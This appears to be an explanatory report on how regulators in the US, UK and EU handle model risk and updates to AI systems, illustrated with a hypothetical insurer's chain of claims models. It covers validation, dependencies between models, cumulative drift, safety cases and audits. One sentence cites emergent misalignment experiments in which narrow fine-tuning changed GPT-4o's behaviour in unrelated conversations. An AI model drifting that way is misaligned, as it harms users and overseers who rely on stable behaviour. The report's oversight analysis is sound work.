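US bank regulators mostly don't approve individual model changes. Instead, they expect a bank to know which models it uses, rank them by risk and have independent experts check them. From 2011, their main guidance was a letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

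A bank starts by listing the models it is developing or using. It then judges each model's materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the model's output) with purpose (what the bank uses it for). A model that helps a bank meet a legal requirement generally ranks above one that doesn't. The bank also considers each model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. For a model of low materiality, the bank may only need to list it and watch for signs that it has become more material.

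Banks normally validate a model before first using it, which means checking whether it performs as expected and what its limits are. The validators examine the design, compare the outputs with what later happened, and review the bank's continuing checks on the model. The agencies use the term "effective challenge" for criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get the faults fixed. A bank that urgently needs a model can start using it before validation is complete, with tighter limits or closer monitoring.

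The agencies let each bank decide how often to repeat a validation, based partly on how often and how much the model changes. This decision would largely determine the insurer's costs. If each new version took three working days to validate, 40 updates a month would take 120 days, or six full-time validators. If the insurer spent three days on each of its ten most important models and half a day on each of the others, it would need 45 days a month, or just over two validators.

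But the insurer could easily put the wrong models in the top ten. For example, several other models rely on the document reader's output, but it looks unimportant on its own because it makes no decisions.

| Model | What it decides | Models that use its output | Importance judged alone | Importance with dependent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Nothing | Coverage checker, fraud scorer, letter writer | Low | High |
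| Coverage checker | Whether the policy covers the claim | Fraud scorer, letter writer | High | High |
| Letter writer | How to explain the decision | None | Medium | Medium |

SR 26-2 advises banks to assess aggregate model risk, including risk from interactions and dependencies among models and from shared data, assumptions or methods. SR 11-7 already recognised these risks, according to Management Solutions (2026). In 2020, the consultancy Guidehouse observed that regulators expected banks to aggregate model risk but prescribed no method, and SR 26-2 doesn't prescribe one either.

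The guidance also has large gaps for a system like the insurer's. It excludes generative and agentic AI, although the agencies say a bank's existing risk practices should guide its controls on them. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules, such as a program that converts dates. If 25 of the insurer's 40 models were generative, the guidance would cover the other 15, which form 105 of the 780 pairs, or about 13%. The agencies won't criticise a bank for not following the guidance, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

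### New guidance for bank examiners on generative AI

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and co-wrote the April guidance, addressed part of this gap on 4 November 2026, when it issued a framework for its examiners that focuses on generative and agentic AI. The framework uses the federal government's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence". It creates no new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves.

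Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises one-time validation may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes through model updates, prompts or suppliers' modifications. Examiners can place each use of AI in one of four risk tiers, based on factors such as how much harm a decision could do, whether the bank can reverse it and how independently the system acts. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top tier and an agent's messages to customers in the second. By analogy, the insurer's letter writer could move up a tier if the insurer stopped asking a person to approve its letters, even if the model hadn't changed.

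The OCC also addresses changes that a bank may not know about. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that suppliers can add AI functions to a product or modify its underlying models without changing the contract. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the supplier may rent its model from a company that has no contract with the bank. The bank remains accountable in either case. If the insurer rented its document reader from such a supplier, its contract would need to require advance notice of any new version, and the supplier would need the same guarantee from the company that provides the model.

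When a system has made mistakes, the framework suggests that the bank identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and verify independently that it has put things right. This would help the policyholders whose claims the insurer wrongly refused and who never appealed. To find them, the insurer would need to have recorded which reader handled each claim.

### Britain's model risk principles

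The British rules have a wider technical scope. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, set them out in *SS1/23* (2023). Since May 2024, they have applied to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must apply the rules to all types of models that inform business decisions, regardless of the technology or who developed them. The rules would therefore cover a generative model from an outside supplier if a bank used it to inform such decisions.

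The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the remaining risk. Banks rank their models by materiality and complexity, and their inventory should help them identify models that depend on one another. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), which explains the final policy, covers self-recalibrating models and other model changes in the same clause. This matters for components that keep learning in live use, such as GPT-5's router.

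The revisions in April 2026 were small. The PRA now expects these banks to judge their stress-test models against SS1/23 as well, according to its *LIAF01/26* (2026). The insurer could adopt the British approach by adding two columns to its inventory, one for the models that supply each model's input and another for the models that use its output. Whenever it replaced the document reader, it would see from the second column that the coverage checker needed testing too. Under the British principles, as under the American ones, the bank decides how much testing is enough.

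### The EU's test for a substantial modification

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess whether those systems meet requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, providers do this assessment themselves. They have to repeat it after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

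Article 43 of the Act also allows for changes determined in advance. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider described in the original assessment and technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's plan, except that in most cases no outside body reviews the description.

These duties haven't started yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not handling travel claims, so the insurer's system would probably fall outside it.

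Even if the system were high-risk, it would be debatable whether the insurer had foreseen the April change, because it planned to replace its document reader every month but didn't plan for a different date order. The other half of the definition, whether the change affects compliance, is harder to apply because the insurer's judgment can only be as good as its regression tests. The new reader caused about 1.5% of valid claims to be refused, which could well affect compliance with the accuracy requirement. But the insurer didn't know this when it installed the reader. Based on its own tests, it would have classified the update as an improvement and seen no need for a new assessment.

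The EU AI Act covers interactions between AI systems more fully once a system is in service. Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Article 25 requires a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. An insurer covered by these rules would have a stronger claim to a supplier's version numbers than under an ordinary contract.

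### Fine-tuning someone else's model

The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which many specialists run. Someone who fine-tunes one of these models could become a provider too. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested treating the modifier as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of a fixed threshold instead.

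A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

Fine-tuning all the weights of this model on 10 million tokens of old letters would take the insurer 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The insurer would have to do this 500,000 times to reach a third of the original amount. That would take more than 1,000 years, even if all of its 480 updates a year were fine-tunings of this size and the Commission added them together.

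The test therefore exempts nearly all companies that make specialists from the duties of a model provider. It is a reasonable way to allocate legal work, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In the emergent misalignment experiments, 6,000 training examples were enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour in unrelated conversations.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet their duties, has terms for reusing safety work on similar models. They apply to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. A developer can call a new model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk if three conditions hold:

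1. The new model doesn't create materially different ways for the harm to occur.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

The developer can then skip the outside evaluation otherwise required for that risk. The developer must know the reference model well, and that model must generally have gone through the Code's full risk assessment.

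These terms would suit the insurer badly because they treat lower ability as a sign of safety. That makes sense if the risk is that someone will use a model to build a weapon. But the insurer's risk is that valid claims will be denied, and a weaker model may make more errors. An insurer's version of the rule would require the new model to do at least as well as the old one in each risk category, and to send the same kinds of output to the next model.

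### How small changes add up

A system can go through hundreds of changes that are each too small to need approval. Suppose the insurer may install any update that lowers the share of claims it handles correctly by no more than 0.05 percentage points. Detecting a fall that small from 95%, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, would take about 2.4 million claims for each version. The insurer handles only 100,000 claims a month, so it couldn't enforce this limit.

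If each of the 480 updates in a year used the full allowance, accuracy would fall by 24 points to 71%, but this is very unlikely. If each update were as likely to raise accuracy by 0.05 points as to lower it by 0.05 points, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical net change after a year would be only about 1.1 points (0.05 × √480). The greater risk is that updates lower accuracy on average, for example because the insurer keeps choosing cheaper models. An average loss of 0.01 points per update, a fifth of the allowance, would lower accuracy by 4.8 points in a year.

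The same thing can happen to permissions. Suppose the payment model may pay up to 200 euros without human approval, and a manager raises the limit by 10% every month. No single increase looks like a new purpose for the system, but after a year the limit is about 630 euros.

The insurer can guard against this by comparing each new configuration with a fixed reference as well as the previous configuration. Every three months, it could run the current configuration and the last fully audited one on the same claims. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes about 6,400 claims per configuration, and usually fewer when both process the same claims. This comparison also covers interactions between models, but it wouldn't show which of the 120 or so updates had caused a fall, and the insurer would have to keep 40 old models in working order.

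US device law has a similar safeguard against comparing each version only with the last. A company that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one the maker later changed under its plan. The impact assessment in such a plan also compares each changed version with the unmodified device.

The EU AI Act could encourage providers of older systems to split a redesign into many small updates and call each one insignificant. High-risk systems already in service when the Act's duties begin will generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly. The Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to "a change", and the Act gives no rule for adding several changes together.

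### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It could record how each update affects the whole system. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to AI and divides them into claims, arguments and evidence.

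The insurer's main claim might be that the system wrongly refuses fewer than 1 valid claim in 1,000. Part of the argument could be that it compares the right treatment date with the policy, and this rests on three smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What makes the evidence out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The document reader copies the date correctly | Tests on 2,995 invoices | A new reader |
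| The reader and the coverage checker use the same date order | A format check and a test of both models together | A new reader or a new checker |
| The checker compares the date with the policy correctly | Tests on stored dates near the start and end of policies | A new checker |

When the insurer installs a new reader, software can mark the evidence in the first two rows as out of date. The main claim then lacks support until someone repeats those tests, while the evidence in the third row remains valid. Tracking evidence this way is more useful than a certificate that stays valid for a year or lapses after every update. But if nobody had included the second row, the software would have flagged only the need for new tests of the reader, which the faulty reader would have passed.

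Lee and colleagues propose three tools for keeping safety cases up to date. A builder would import new test results and monitoring data, a validator would help outside reviewers check the argument, and a registry would store the approved versions. Lee and colleagues also warn that an outside company may change a model without notice, which undermines freezing a configuration after certification. The builder could then show a complete safety case for a model that is no longer running, unless the insurer also monitored the rented model for changes.

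Frequent updates would also make it hard to keep the safety case complete. On a route with five models, one is updated about every six days. If the insurer installed each new model first and then took two days to repeat the tests, the route's safety case would be incomplete about a third of the time. Testing before installation would avoid this, but a change elsewhere in the system could still outdate the results before the new model went live.

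Many AI safety cases also have to rely on comparisons, because nobody knows the right answer for every input. The developer argues that the new version is no worse than the one it replaces. Over many updates, small losses can add up unless the developer compares each new version with the same reference. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a single example, a government system for evaluating tenders, which can show how to organise the evidence but not whether doing so prevents failures.

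### Whether approval catches regressions

There is little public evidence that any of these regimes catches regressions that ordinary testing would miss. In SR 26-2, the US agencies draw on 15 years of supervisory experience but don't report how many faulty updates validation stopped or let through. They also acknowledge that material risk can remain after rigorous validation. The PRA discussed AI models with 21 firms in October 2025, but that was an exchange of views (PRA, 2025). The EU's high-risk duties haven't begun, so there is no record to examine.

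An authorised FDA plan is evidence that a maker set its tests in advance and that the regulator accepted them. To judge whether the plan works, someone would also need to know how many bad versions failed those tests and how many passed and caused problems later. Makers have little reason to publish how many versions failed, and some faults in released versions will never be discovered.

A regulator or an internal audit team could directly measure how well the approval process catches faults by submitting updates with known faults in a test environment, without telling the approvers. If the insurer submitted 20 faulty updates and its process caught 14, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Some of the planted faults would have to arise between models, such as a changed date order, because otherwise the test would measure only how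 well the insurer checks its models one at a time.
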